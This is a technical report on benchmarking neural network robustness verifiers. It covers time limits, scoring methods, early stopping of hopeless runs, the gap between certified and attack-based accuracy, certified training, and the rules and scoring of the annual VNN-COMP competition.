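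The limit can also be based on how the systems respond to more resources. According to the slides in TPTP's *Resource Limit Independence*, every theorem prover has a "Peter Principle Point", beyond which a linear increase in resources has little effect. A realistic limit lets every system reach its point, so the comparison depends only on which problems each system can solve.

Neural network verifiers should behave similarly, because each further level of splitting can double the number of subproblems. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) provide data to test this in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*. They ran three branch-and-bound verifiers on eleven benchmarks, where each tool supported the networks, with a limit of 600 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100 graphics card.

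On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, α,β-CROWN settled 193 of 500 instances and ran out of time on the other 307. Each of the three verifiers needed more than ten seconds for only 11 to 15 of the instances it settled. At 600 seconds each, the 307 timeouts account for about 51.2 of the 51.7 hours α,β-CROWN used. A ten-second limit would have given nearly the same score in less than an hour and a half.

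The same tool behaved differently on a fully connected MNIST network, where it settled 868 of 960 images in 31.4 hours. Excluding timeouts, the average was about 67 seconds per settled image, so at least 80 images must have taken longer than ten seconds. The time after which few more images are settled therefore depends on the network as well as the verifier. A benchmark with several networks would need either a limit long enough for all of them or a separate limit for each.

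### Rankings that change with the limit

A change of order like the one between tools A and B also occurs in practice. In *PEREGRINN*, Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) tested a complete verifier that repeatedly solves a simplified version of the verification problem. Its main new feature is a penalty that steers each solution towards values the real network could produce. They ran the full verifier and two other versions, one with a simpler penalty and one with none, on 200 MNIST instances to compare them.

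The full verifier proved more instances than either simpler version only when the time limit was above about 1.2 seconds. The extra guidance probably helps only when the search is long enough. Someone who tested the three versions with a one-second limit could have concluded that the extra guidance was useless.

One remedy is to report results at several limits. Each limit may need its own run, because some tools plan their work around the limit. The number of proofs found in the first minute of a ten-minute run may therefore differ from the number found in a one-minute run. On the fully connected MNIST networks that Kaulen and colleagues tested, α,β-CROWN spent the first 40% of its time tightening bounds with mixed-integer programming. This stage lasts up to 240 seconds with a 600-second limit. With a 60-second limit and the same setting, it would last only 24 seconds, and splitting would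 begin much earlier.

A single score at one time limit also doesn't distinguish slow verifiers from loose ones, as the zeros in Li and colleagues' comparison showed. This makes no difference to a user who needs an answer within a minute, but a user deciding whether to pay for more computing needs to know that more time would settle at least 17 of B's undecided images and none of A's. Publishing why each benchmark run ended would help and would take almost no extra work.

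### What a second buys

Faster hardware has much the same effect as a longer limit. If B ran ten times faster on a new machine, it would prove 55 images robust within 60 seconds and overtake A, even though neither program had changed. Li and colleagues used an Nvidia T4, which is far less powerful than the H100 that Kaulen and colleagues used, so time limits in the two studies are not directly comparable.

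Running all tools on the same machine solves only part of the problem. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared five verifiers that run on ordinary processors (CPUs) with three that use graphics cards (GPUs). They point out that a GPU verifier occupies the whole card for one image, while a CPU with many cores can work on many images at once. A 32-core machine running 32 single-core verifiers in parallel, each taking 60 seconds, would finish one image every 1.9 seconds on average. A limit of 60 seconds per image doesn't reflect this difference. GPUs also usually cost more to run. König and colleagues found no unbiased way to compare the two groups, so they analysed them both together and separately.

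A benchmark can also measure processor time instead of elapsed time. A program that keeps 32 cores busy for 60 seconds uses 1,920 seconds of processor time. According to TPTP, processor time emphasises the efficiency of the algorithm and its code, while elapsed time reflects the user's wait and encourages developers to use all cores. Processor time is of little use for GPU verifiers because it excludes the work done on the GPU. A benchmark can also fix the price of the hardware. According to Ladner and colleagues, teams in the annual competition choose among rented machines of equal cost.

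Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, compared methods that find the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example by solving many small optimisation problems, mostly linear programs. They reported running times, but tried to avoid the dependence on hardware by also counting the linear programs each method solved, a number that depends much less on the machine.

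Their results also show a weakness of this measure, which is that a faster method can solve more linear programs. On a network with three layers of 50 neurons, LayerCert-Both solved an average of 1,844 programs in 128 seconds, while an earlier method, GeoCert-Lip, solved 924 in 317 seconds. One reason is that LayerCert's programs are often smaller. Another is that every method ran out of time on at least one image for this network, and a faster method solves more programs before it reaches the limit. When runs end in timeouts, the number of operations therefore depends on the hardware again. The measure also can't be used to compare these methods with bound propagation, which solves no linear programs.

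### Curves instead of a single score

A cactus plot shows the results for every time limit up to the longest one tested. To draw it, researchers sort a tool's running times on the instances it solved and plot each time against the number of instances solved by then. The curve stays low while instances are easy and climbs steeply as they become hard. Suppose tool A's curve is flat because it proves 40 images in one second each, and it proves no others. Tool B's curve reaches 38 images at 60 seconds and 55 at 600 seconds, so B overtakes A at some limit between 60 and 600 seconds.

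Lim and colleagues use a similar graph, the performance profile, which plots the number of solved instances against time. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method solves more instances at every limit shown. They found this when comparing LayerCert-Both with GeoCert-Lip on all 12 networks they tested, with limits up to 1,800 seconds, so the choice of limit within that range doesn't change how the two methods rank. For the three versions of Khedr and colleagues' verifier, the curves cross, and the graph shows the limits at which the ranking changes.

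Neither graph shows which instances a tool solved. Among the CPU verifiers that König and colleagues ran on MNIST networks with ReLU neurons, VeriNet solved 1,799 of 2,500 instances and nnenum solved 1,754. The totals are close, but each tool solved instances on which the other ran out of time. Using both would therefore solve more instances than using VeriNet alone, but neither a single score nor a pair of curves would show how many more.

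### Average times and penalties

An average running time has to include some value for timeouts. Lim and colleagues enter the limit itself, 1,800 seconds, and note that this underestimates the true time. A penalised average enters a multiple of the limit instead. If the limit is T, the number of images is n and u of them are undecided, the average with penalty factor k is

(total time on settled images + k · T · u) / n.

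With T = 60 and k = 2, A's average is (40 · 1 + 60 · 120)/100 = 72.4 seconds, and B's is (68 · 20 + 32 · 120)/100 = 52.0 seconds. The factor k is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the ranking here. A's average is 0.4 + 36k and B's is 13.6 + 19.2k, so B has the lower average for every k of at least 1. As k grows, the ranking of any set of tools approaches their ranking by number of undecided images.

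Whether a counterexample counts as a solution matters more. B has the better average because it settles 68 images, 30 of them by finding counterexamples. If only proofs count and B's proofs also take 20 seconds on average, B has 62 unsolved images and a penalised average of 82.0 seconds, which puts A ahead. A penalised average therefore measures how quickly a tool finds proofs or counterexamples, while certified accuracy measures only how many proofs it finds.

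Leaving timeouts out of the average would be much worse than choosing a poor penalty. König and colleagues gave each verifier 3,600 seconds per instance and counted each timeout as 3,600 seconds, with no added penalty. They averaged over the 1,913 MNIST instances that at least one CPU verifier had settled. The last two columns of the table are derived from their figures.

| Verifier | Settled, of 1,913 | Average, timeouts as 3,600 s | Average, settled only | Average, timeouts as 7,200 s |
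|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 263 s | 52 s | 478 s |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 389 s | 98 s | 688 s |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 1,801 s | 162 s | 3,517 s |
| Neurify | 871 | 1,964 s | 7 s | 3,925 s |
| BaBSB | 358 | 3,241 s | 1,682 s | 6,167 s |

If the average covered only the instances each verifier settled, Neurify would appear to be by far the fastest. It settled fewer than half as many instances as VeriNet, and those were evidently quick for it. Doubling the time counted for each timeout doesn't change the ranking of the five verifiers.

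The averages also exclude the 587 instances that no CPU verifier settled. Including them would raise VeriNet's average from 263 to about 1,047 seconds. The order of the tools would stay the same, since this would add the same 587 timeouts to each. But excluding them makes the averages depend on which tools took part, because a new verifier that settled some of those instances would bring them into every tool's average.

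### Runs that stopped at different times

Survival analysis was developed for data in which some observations end early, such as medical studies that finish while many patients are still alive. A timeout is the same kind of observation, because we know only that the run would have taken longer than the limit.

The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each run for as long as it lasted. Suppose that a verifier proves 40 of 100 images robust within 60 seconds. Of the other 60 runs, researchers stop 30 at random and let 30 continue to 600 seconds, and the verifier proves 6 of those images robust. The estimated share still undecided after 600 seconds is

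0.60 × 24/30 = 0.48.

A 600-second limit for every image would therefore have given an estimated certified accuracy of 52%. But the verifier has proved only 46 images robust, so the guaranteed lower limit on robust accuracy is 46%.

If all runs have the same time limit, the Kaplan–Meier estimate gives the same curve as a performance profile, so it adds nothing. It is useful when runs stop at different times for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, for example because a shared computer shut down. It is misleading if someone stops the runs that look hopeless, because the remaining runs are easier than average.

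An image with a counterexample will never have a proof, so treating its run as one that merely stopped early would overstate how many proofs a tool finds. In the two-tool example, if B's 30 counterexamples all came before its first proof, the estimate for 60 seconds would be 38/70, or 54%, instead of 38%. This is much the same error as dropping images from the denominator.

### Limits for each image or for the whole set

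A single time limit for every image suits a benchmark whose networks are similar in size, but not one whose networks range from 50 neurons to 200,000. In the annual competition, whoever proposes a benchmark can set a different time limit for each instance, according to Ladner and colleagues. Certified accuracy is still a valid lower limit, since only proofs count, but it is harder to interpret because the percentage no longer corresponds to a single time limit, and whoever sets the time limits can favour fast or thorough tools.

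A time limit for the whole set of images lets the tool decide how to divide the time among them. TPTP lists this as an alternative to a limit per problem, with 15 to 90 seconds for each problem in the batch. At 60 seconds per image, the total for 100 images is 6,000 seconds. Tool B uses 1,360 seconds on the 68 images that it settles within a minute, which leaves 4,640 seconds for the other 32, or 145 seconds each instead of 60, within the same total limit. Tool A gains nothing, because its bounds do not improve with time.

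If the time limit applies to the whole set of images, the score also measures how well a tool divides its time among them. A tool could use all its time on the first difficult image unless its developers built in their own limit. Whether it verifies a particular image may also depend on which other images are in the set, which makes the results harder to reproduce on a different sample.

### Stopping hopeless runs early

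Most of the computing time added by a long limit is spent on runs that end without an answer. Kaulen and colleagues tried to recognise these runs while they were still in progress.

1. The verifier runs for ten seconds.
2. If it has not settled the image, the method records a set of measurements. Some describe the problem at the start, such as the first bounds, the lowest margin found by an attack and the number of unstable neurons. Others describe the search so far, such as the current bounds, the number of subproblems and the depth of the tree.
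3. A classifier estimates how likely the run is to reach 600 seconds without an answer. It is a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees. Each checkpoint has its own classifier.
4. If the estimate is above a threshold, the run stops and the result is "unknown". Otherwise the verifier continues for another ten seconds.

Stopping early can lose proofs that the verifier would have found later, but it cannot create a false proof, so certified accuracy remains a valid lower limit. A threshold of 0.99 keeps these losses small, while 0.5 saves more time. The table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN settled in four of the benchmarks and how much GPU time it used.

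| Network | No early stopping | Threshold 0.99 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 193 in 51.7 h | 192 in 2.5 h | 188 in 1.1 h |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 361 in 24.7 h | 360 in 4.9 h | 343 in 1.0 h |
| MNIST, fully connected, 5 layers | 868 in 31.4 h | 868 in 22.0 h | 840 in 15.1 h |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 979 in 1.3 h | 969 in 1.0 h | 967 in 0.9 h |

Across all three verifiers and all benchmarks, the higher threshold saved 64% of the running time on average. The classifiers recognised 84% of the timeouts and stopped 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, counting only runs that lasted more than ten seconds.

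The method fails in the last row, where α,β-CROWN had settled 979 of 980 instances, so the classifiers had almost no timeouts to learn from. They stopped ten runs that would have succeeded and saved about 15 minutes.

On the small CIFAR-10 network, a plain ten-second limit would have taken even less time than early stopping, at most 1.4 hours, but it would have lost at least 11 instances rather than one. Early stopping is most useful when a few slow runs succeed and the measurements can distinguish them from the many that don't.

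The reported saving leaves out the time needed to collect the training data. Kaulen and colleagues simulated early stopping on runs they had already recorded in full. They divided each benchmark into five parts and tested the method on each part with classifiers trained on the other four. Someone starting with 500 new images would therefore have to run 400 of them for up to 600 seconds each to train the classifiers. Early stopping on the remaining 100 would then save only about 13% of the total time, if the average saving applied. The percentage would be higher with a smaller training set or more images to verify. Training the classifiers takes less than a quarter of a second each.

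Early stopping could also distort a comparison between closely matched verifiers, because it affects some more than others. On the small CIFAR-10 network, VeriNet lost 8 of its 176 settled instances at the higher threshold, while α,β-CROWN lost 1 of 193. Each classifier is also trained to predict whether a run will finish within a specific limit on a specific machine. With a different limit or a slower graphics card, some of the training runs would end differently, and the classifiers would need retraining.

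## What makes up the gap between certified and PGD accuracy

An image that survives PGD but has no proof belongs to one of two groups. Either it has a counterexample that PGD missed, or it is robust and the verifier failed to prove it. Together the two groups make up the whole gap:

PGD accuracy − certified accuracy = M + U.

The missed part, M, is PGD accuracy minus robust accuracy, and the unproved part, U, is robust accuracy minus certified accuracy. A benchmark normally gives only their sum, which is the gap between certified and PGD accuracy.

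The gap consists of inputs whose counterexamples PGD misses (M) and robust inputs that the verifier fails to certify (U), and both parts can be large. Tjeng and colleagues solved small MNIST networks exactly, so we can calculate both parts of the gap between PGD accuracy and the best earlier certified accuracy. At ε = 0.1, M was 0.27 percentage points and U was 1.44. At ε = 0.4, M was 9.76 points and U was 13.51. Missed counterexamples made up 16% of the gap at ε = 0.1 and 42% at ε = 0.4.

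### Measuring each part

Running a stronger attack and a better verifier on the undecided images gives minimums for M and U. Each new counterexample is one that PGD missed, so it counts toward M, and each new proof shows that an image was already robust, so it counts toward U.

U has two causes, loose bounds and lack of time. Running the same verifier with a longer limit shows how many proofs failed for lack of time. Running a complete verifier on the images that an incomplete one left undecided shows how many proofs failed because of loose bounds. All of these experiments give minimums, and only a complete verifier that finishes every image can measure M and U exactly.

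A complete verifier that sometimes runs out of time still narrows the possible ranges of M and U. Suppose 72% of the images survive PGD. The verifier proves 60% of all images robust, finds counterexamples for another 3% and times out on the remaining 9%. Robust accuracy is then between 60% and 69%, so M is between 3 and 12 points and U is between 0 and 9. Their sum is always 12.

In general, a complete verifier supplies its own upper limit:

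certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ certified accuracy + timeout rate.

If the verifier first runs the same PGD attack as the benchmark, this upper limit can't be higher than PGD accuracy. It is lower whenever the verifier finds a counterexample that PGD missed.

### Six networks and their ranges

Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, provides the figures for such a calculation. It uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a method that mixes adversarial and certified training. Three use a standard seven-layer design called CNN-7, and the others use a wider version of it. TinyImageNet, one of the two datasets, has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 runs, or 5%. The last column below adds the timeout rate to certified accuracy.

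| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
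| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

These upper limits are correct only if the timeout column counts every undecided run. A run can also end without an answer because the program crashes or the graphics card runs out of memory. If the column leaves out such runs, the true upper limits are higher by the share of runs left out.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but either network could be more robust. If all the wide network's timeouts were robust images and all the standard network's were vulnerable, the wide network would be ahead by 8.57 points. In the opposite case, the standard network would be ahead by 12.34 points.

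A less extreme assumption is that the same share p of the timed-out images is robust in both networks. Their robust accuracies are then 66.04 + 6.58p and 60.28 + 14.33p, which are equal at p = 0.74. The wide network is more robust if more than about 74% of these images are robust, and nobody knows whether that many are.

The other two pairs are also undecided, though less evenly balanced. At 8/255, the standard network is ahead whenever p is the same for both networks. If p differs, the wide network could lead by at most 0.43 points, because the ranges overlap only between 35.49% and 35.92%. On TinyImageNet, the wide network is ahead whenever p is the same for both, but the standard network could lead by up to 1.82 points if p differs.

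### Sixty instances from these networks

The competition used only 60 of the 60,000 images, chosen to be hard. For each network, the benchmark includes two images that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of this sample, compared with 5% of the full set, so a tool's score on the benchmark is not an estimate of certified accuracy.

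The table gives the results of five tools, along with their results on 200 images from CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Tool | Certified training: proofs | Certified training: counterexamples | CIFAR-100: proofs | CIFAR-100: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 127 | 33 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 125 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 104 | 33 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 88 | 31 |
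| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 | 33 |

The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 38 of the 60 instances, or 63.3%. No tool settled 21 of them.

The published running times give some indication of whether the timed-out instances have counterexamples. The instances seem to be ordered, network by network, from the fastest group to the slowest. If so, the tools settled three of the 18 earlier timeouts, and all three had counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found two of these in 12 and 29 seconds, although it had earlier run for 1,000 seconds on each without an answer, possibly because the earlier runs used its standard configuration, while its developers chose the settings for the competition.

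Some of the timeouts would therefore belong to M. However, the three images are a poor guide to the other 15, because one successful attack is enough to show that an image is vulnerable, while a robust image stays undecided until the verifier finishes the whole proof.

### What PGD and simple bounds achieve

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the instance. On the 60 instances it found the same 11 counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, so the more elaborate tool's search found none that plain PGD could not. M was still not zero, because Vibecheck found a twelfth counterexample that both tools had missed, though it missed one of their 11.

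On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple again matched the best tools, finding 33 counterexamples. This is weaker evidence about M because the benchmark's proposers knowingly kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound verifiers. An attack is most likely to find counterexamples that another attack has already found.

SuperSimple's two zeros may be due to its hardware, so they don't establish that bound propagation without splitting proves nothing on such networks. SuperSimple ran on a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, while the other four tools in the table had one. On that machine, optimising the slopes of a deep network with 100 classes may well take longer than the 100 seconds allowed for each CIFAR-100 image.

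The selection of images also put SuperSimple at a disadvantage. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out every image that plain CROWN can prove, so SuperSimple's second step had almost no chance there. The certified training benchmark has no such filter, but α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out on 36 of its 60 instances. Vibecheck proved four of the easier instances in under 1.5 seconds each. These proofs probably needed little or no splitting, and SuperSimple might have found some of them on a GPU.

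SuperSimple's proof step works on other benchmarks. It proved 21 instances on a benchmark of small fully connected image classifiers, compared with 25 for the best tools, and 120 on a malware classification benchmark, compared with 121. Rerunning it with a GPU and a longer time limit would show how much loose bounds contribute to each zero score.

### Adversarial and certified training

In the older comparison at 60 seconds per image, training affected the gap more than the choice of verifier did. Mao and colleagues show that this still holds with newer training methods, a newer verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds. They trained the same CNN-7 design with two adversarial and six certified methods for each of five combinations of dataset and radius. The table compares PGD adversarial training with the certified method that reached the highest certified accuracy in each case. TAPS, the best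 on MNIST, computes intervals for the first layers of the network and runs PGD on the rest.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | about 0% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.58% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | about 0% | 93.83% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS | 98.56% | 93.95% | 94.66% |
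| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | about 0% | 33.16% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 28.49% |

Mao and colleagues computed the upper limits for the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack. For the other networks, they combined PGD with the counterexamples that their verifier, MN-BaB, found while splitting. In the certified rows, the difference between the last two columns is at most 3.28 points and should therefore consist almost entirely of images that MN-BaB left undecided. In the PGD rows, the gap is nearly as large as the upper limit.

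"About 0%" means that MN-BaB certified none of the first ten test images, a small sample. For a network with a certified accuracy of 26%, none of ten random images would be certified about 5% of the time. MN-BaB certified no images for any of the ten adversarially trained networks, which makes a figure near zero more plausible, but the results for each dataset come from the same few images.

A network with no proven robust images can sometimes still be compared with another, because the upper limit on its robust accuracy still holds. On MNIST at 0.3, at least 93.95% of the test images are robust for the TAPS network and at most 93.83% for the PGD network, so the TAPS network must be robust on at least 12 more of the 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the PGD network's robust accuracy can be at most 0.52 points higher than the MTL-IBP network's, although its accuracy on unaltered images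 is over 24 points higher.

For other pairs, it is unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, the PGD network's robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 72.41%, a range that covers every possible value for the MTL-IBP network. The result also depends on which adversarial method is chosen for the comparison. EDAC, a more recent method, reached an upper limit of 95.02% on MNIST at 0.3 and 42.48% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so it may well be more robust than the certified networks in both cases.

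### Why certified training narrows the gap

The main reason for the gap is probably the number of unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues estimated their share by drawing 50 random inputs around each image and counting the neurons that changed state. This count can miss unstable neurons but can't include stable ones. For certified networks, the estimate was close to the maximum that interval bounds allow, so it can't have missed many.

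On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained with interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC. A verifier then has fewer neurons to split, which reduces U.

M should shrink as well. Each switching neuron puts a kink in the loss, and PGD has fewer places to get stuck when there are fewer kinks. Mao and colleagues point out that certified training often uses a weak single-step attack, with results similar to those of stronger attacks. That fits the explanation, although it doesn't measure M directly.

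Keeping neurons stable restricts what the network can learn. When training minimises the worst loss that interval bounds allow, loose bounds cause it to also penalise errors that no real input could produce. The network can avoid this penalty only by keeping its bounds tight, which lowers its clean accuracy.

Newer methods relax the restriction. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − w) · (loss found by PGD) + w · (loss allowed by interval bounds),

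with a weight w between 0 and 1. At w = 0 this is adversarial training, and at w = 1 it is training with intervals alone. PGD underestimates the worst loss in the box and intervals overestimate it, so a mixture can come closer to the true value than either. SABR, another recent method, reaches a similar compromise by computing intervals only over a small box around the point that PGD found.

### Networks that only a complete verifier can certify

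A small weight on the interval loss leaves the bounds looser, so more of the proofs depend on branch and bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that, on a published MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of the images and a complete one certified 63.24%. The incomplete verifier therefore failed to certify at least 11.89% of the images because its bounds were too loose. For the corresponding network at 8/255, the difference between the two verifiers was only 0.80 percentage points.

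They also retrained networks with published settings and tested them with CROWN and an ordinary attack. The next table compares the gaps they found with those of Mao and colleagues, who used MN-BaB and its counterexamples. The two studies used the same training methods but different networks, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Gap at 2/255, CROWN | Gap at 2/255, MN-BaB | Gap at 8/255, CROWN | Gap at 8/255, MN-BaB |
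|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.29 | 0.11 | 3.30 | 0.20 |
| CROWN-IBP | 3.85 | 0.17 | 2.55 | 0.18 |
| SABR | 17.77 | 1.95 | 4.30 | 0.77 |
| MTL-IBP | 18.67 | 3.28 | 5.73 | 0.61 |

At 2/255, the gap between PGD accuracy and the accuracy CROWN certifies is about 18 points on the networks from the two newer methods and about 4 on the others. CROWN results alone could therefore make the newer networks look less robust than the others. CROWN certified 50.09% on the MTL-IBP network and 53.21% on the interval network, but the complete verifier certified over eight points more on the MTL-IBP network than on the interval network.

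The choice of verifier can also change the order of networks trained with a single method. Kaulen and colleagues compared certified accuracy under CROWN and α,β-CROWN, using a rank correlation that is 1 if both verifiers put the networks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.98 for twelve MTL-IBP networks at 8/255, but only 0.33 for ten at 2/255. Loose bounds evidently prevent far more proofs on some of those ten networks than on others.

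A shorter time limit seems to affect the ranking of networks less than their certified accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit for α,β-CROWN from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, certified accuracies fell, but mostly the same networks still offered the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

### The cost in clean accuracy

In Mao and colleagues' results, the best certified network in each setting has lower clean accuracy than a PGD-trained network. The difference is less than one point on MNIST, about 10 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 11 on TinyImageNet and 24 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

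Part of this cost came from poorly chosen training settings. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for settings that gave good combinations of clean and certified accuracy, with 300 training runs for each method and benchmark. Some of their networks were better on both measures:

| Training | Dataset and ε | Mao and colleagues: clean / certified | Kaulen and colleagues: clean / certified |
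|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 77.86% / 63.61% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| MTL-IBP | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

With the SABR network in the first row, the accuracy loss at 2/255 falls from about 10 points to 7. At 8/255, better settings helped the older method but not MTL-IBP, and the accuracy loss remains large.

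All these figures are somewhat too high as predictions for new images, because both groups chose their settings by results on the test images. The proofs for the tested images are still valid. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search at 2/255, choosing settings by results on a fifth of the training images they had set aside, the networks did worse on the test set for every method. Results also varied with the random seed used in training, with a standard deviation of up to half a percentage point.

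The two competition networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 suggest that some of the recovered clean accuracy comes with a wider gap. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network has 78.82% clean accuracy and a gap of 3.28 points. The standard competition network has 83.54% clean accuracy, with 6.58% of images undecided, and the wide one has 85.37%, with 14.33% undecided. Three networks from two projects with different verifiers can't establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that a looser constraint on the bounds lets a network classify more images correctly and leaves more of them hard to prove.

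## Time limits, scoring and wrong answers in the annual competition

A false proof raises a verifier's certified accuracy, because a benchmark normally counts every image that the verifier declares robust. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, checks for false proofs and deducts points for them. It also sets a separate time limit for each instance, whereas the comparison described in this report allows 60 seconds for every image. Each team prepares and tunes its own tool.

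### From two files to a verdict

The tool receives each instance as two files and a time limit. One file contains the network in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. The other specifies the property in VNN-LIB, a language for constraints on inputs and outputs. The property file describes what would count as a counterexample. For a photograph of a cat, it gives the allowed range of every pixel value and requires some other class to score at least as high as "cat". If no input meets all these conditions, the network is robust on that image.

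Each team supplies scripts that install its tool and run it on an instance, so the organisers can run the whole competition automatically. Teams choose their settings before the final test sets are public. They also choose one of three machines, which cost the same to rent from Amazon's cloud service:

| Machine | Virtual processor cores | Memory | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
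| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the g5 machine and the other three on the m5.

A tool that reports a counterexample must write the input to a file. The organisers run the network on that input with ONNX Runtime, a standard program, and ignore any output the tool recorded. If the tool reaches the time limit before it finishes, the system stops it.

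Some tools take much longer than others to start, so the organisers measure each tool's startup time on tiny networks and adjust its time limits to compensate. In 2026 the startup time ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. One benchmark allows only 20 seconds per instance, so without the adjustment ACT would have spent more than half of that time starting up.

### Six hours for a benchmark

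Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a proposer's time limits for the instances of one benchmark may total at most six hours. The table shows how differently proposers divided the time in 2026. The last column is the total divided by the number of instances.

| Benchmark | Instances | Sum of limits | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 18 | 6.0 h | 20 min |
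| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 60 | 15.0 h | 15 min |
| ML4ACOPF, power grids | 69 | 11.5 h | 10 min |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 6.0 h | 116 s |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 200 | 5.6 h | 100 s |
| CORA, image classifiers | 180 | 1.5 h | 30 s |
| SafeNLP, sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 6.0 h | 20 s |

LinearizeNN and ML4ACOPF exceed the six-hour cap. The extra time probably made little difference to the leading tools on LinearizeNN, since nine of them solved all 60 instances.

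The ACAS Xu limit of 116 seconds is the six-hour cap divided by the benchmark's 186 instances. When researchers first verified these properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The CORA team chose its short limit to encourage fast verification.

### What the points reward

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and none for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, which cancels 15 correct ones.

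Suppose that a tool is unsure of an answer, and that e is the probability that the answer is wrong and that the organisers find out. Answering is then worth

10(1 − e) − 150e = 10 − 160e

points on average, compared with zero for "unknown". It pays to answer whenever e is below 1/16, or 6.25%. If only a quarter of false proofs came to light, a tool could gain points from "proofs" of which almost a quarter were false.

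A "proof" in the competition does not always come from a deterministic verifier. SobolBox tests sample inputs and searches for extreme outputs. When it finds no violation, it may report the property as proved, though its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 the organisers credited it with 204 proofs and found two errors. It got full marks on two benchmarks, including LinearizeNN. NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

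The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others are scored in proportion to their points. The final score is the sum of these scores, so all benchmarks have equal weight but individual instances do not. A correct answer was worth 8.3 points of the final score on Cersyve, which has 12 instances, and 0.09 on SafeNLP.

A negative total on a benchmark becomes a score of zero, which limits the penalty for wrong answers. NeuralSAT solved 963 SafeNLP instances correctly and got 86 wrong. Its total was 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points, so its score was zero. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished third overall instead of fourth, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

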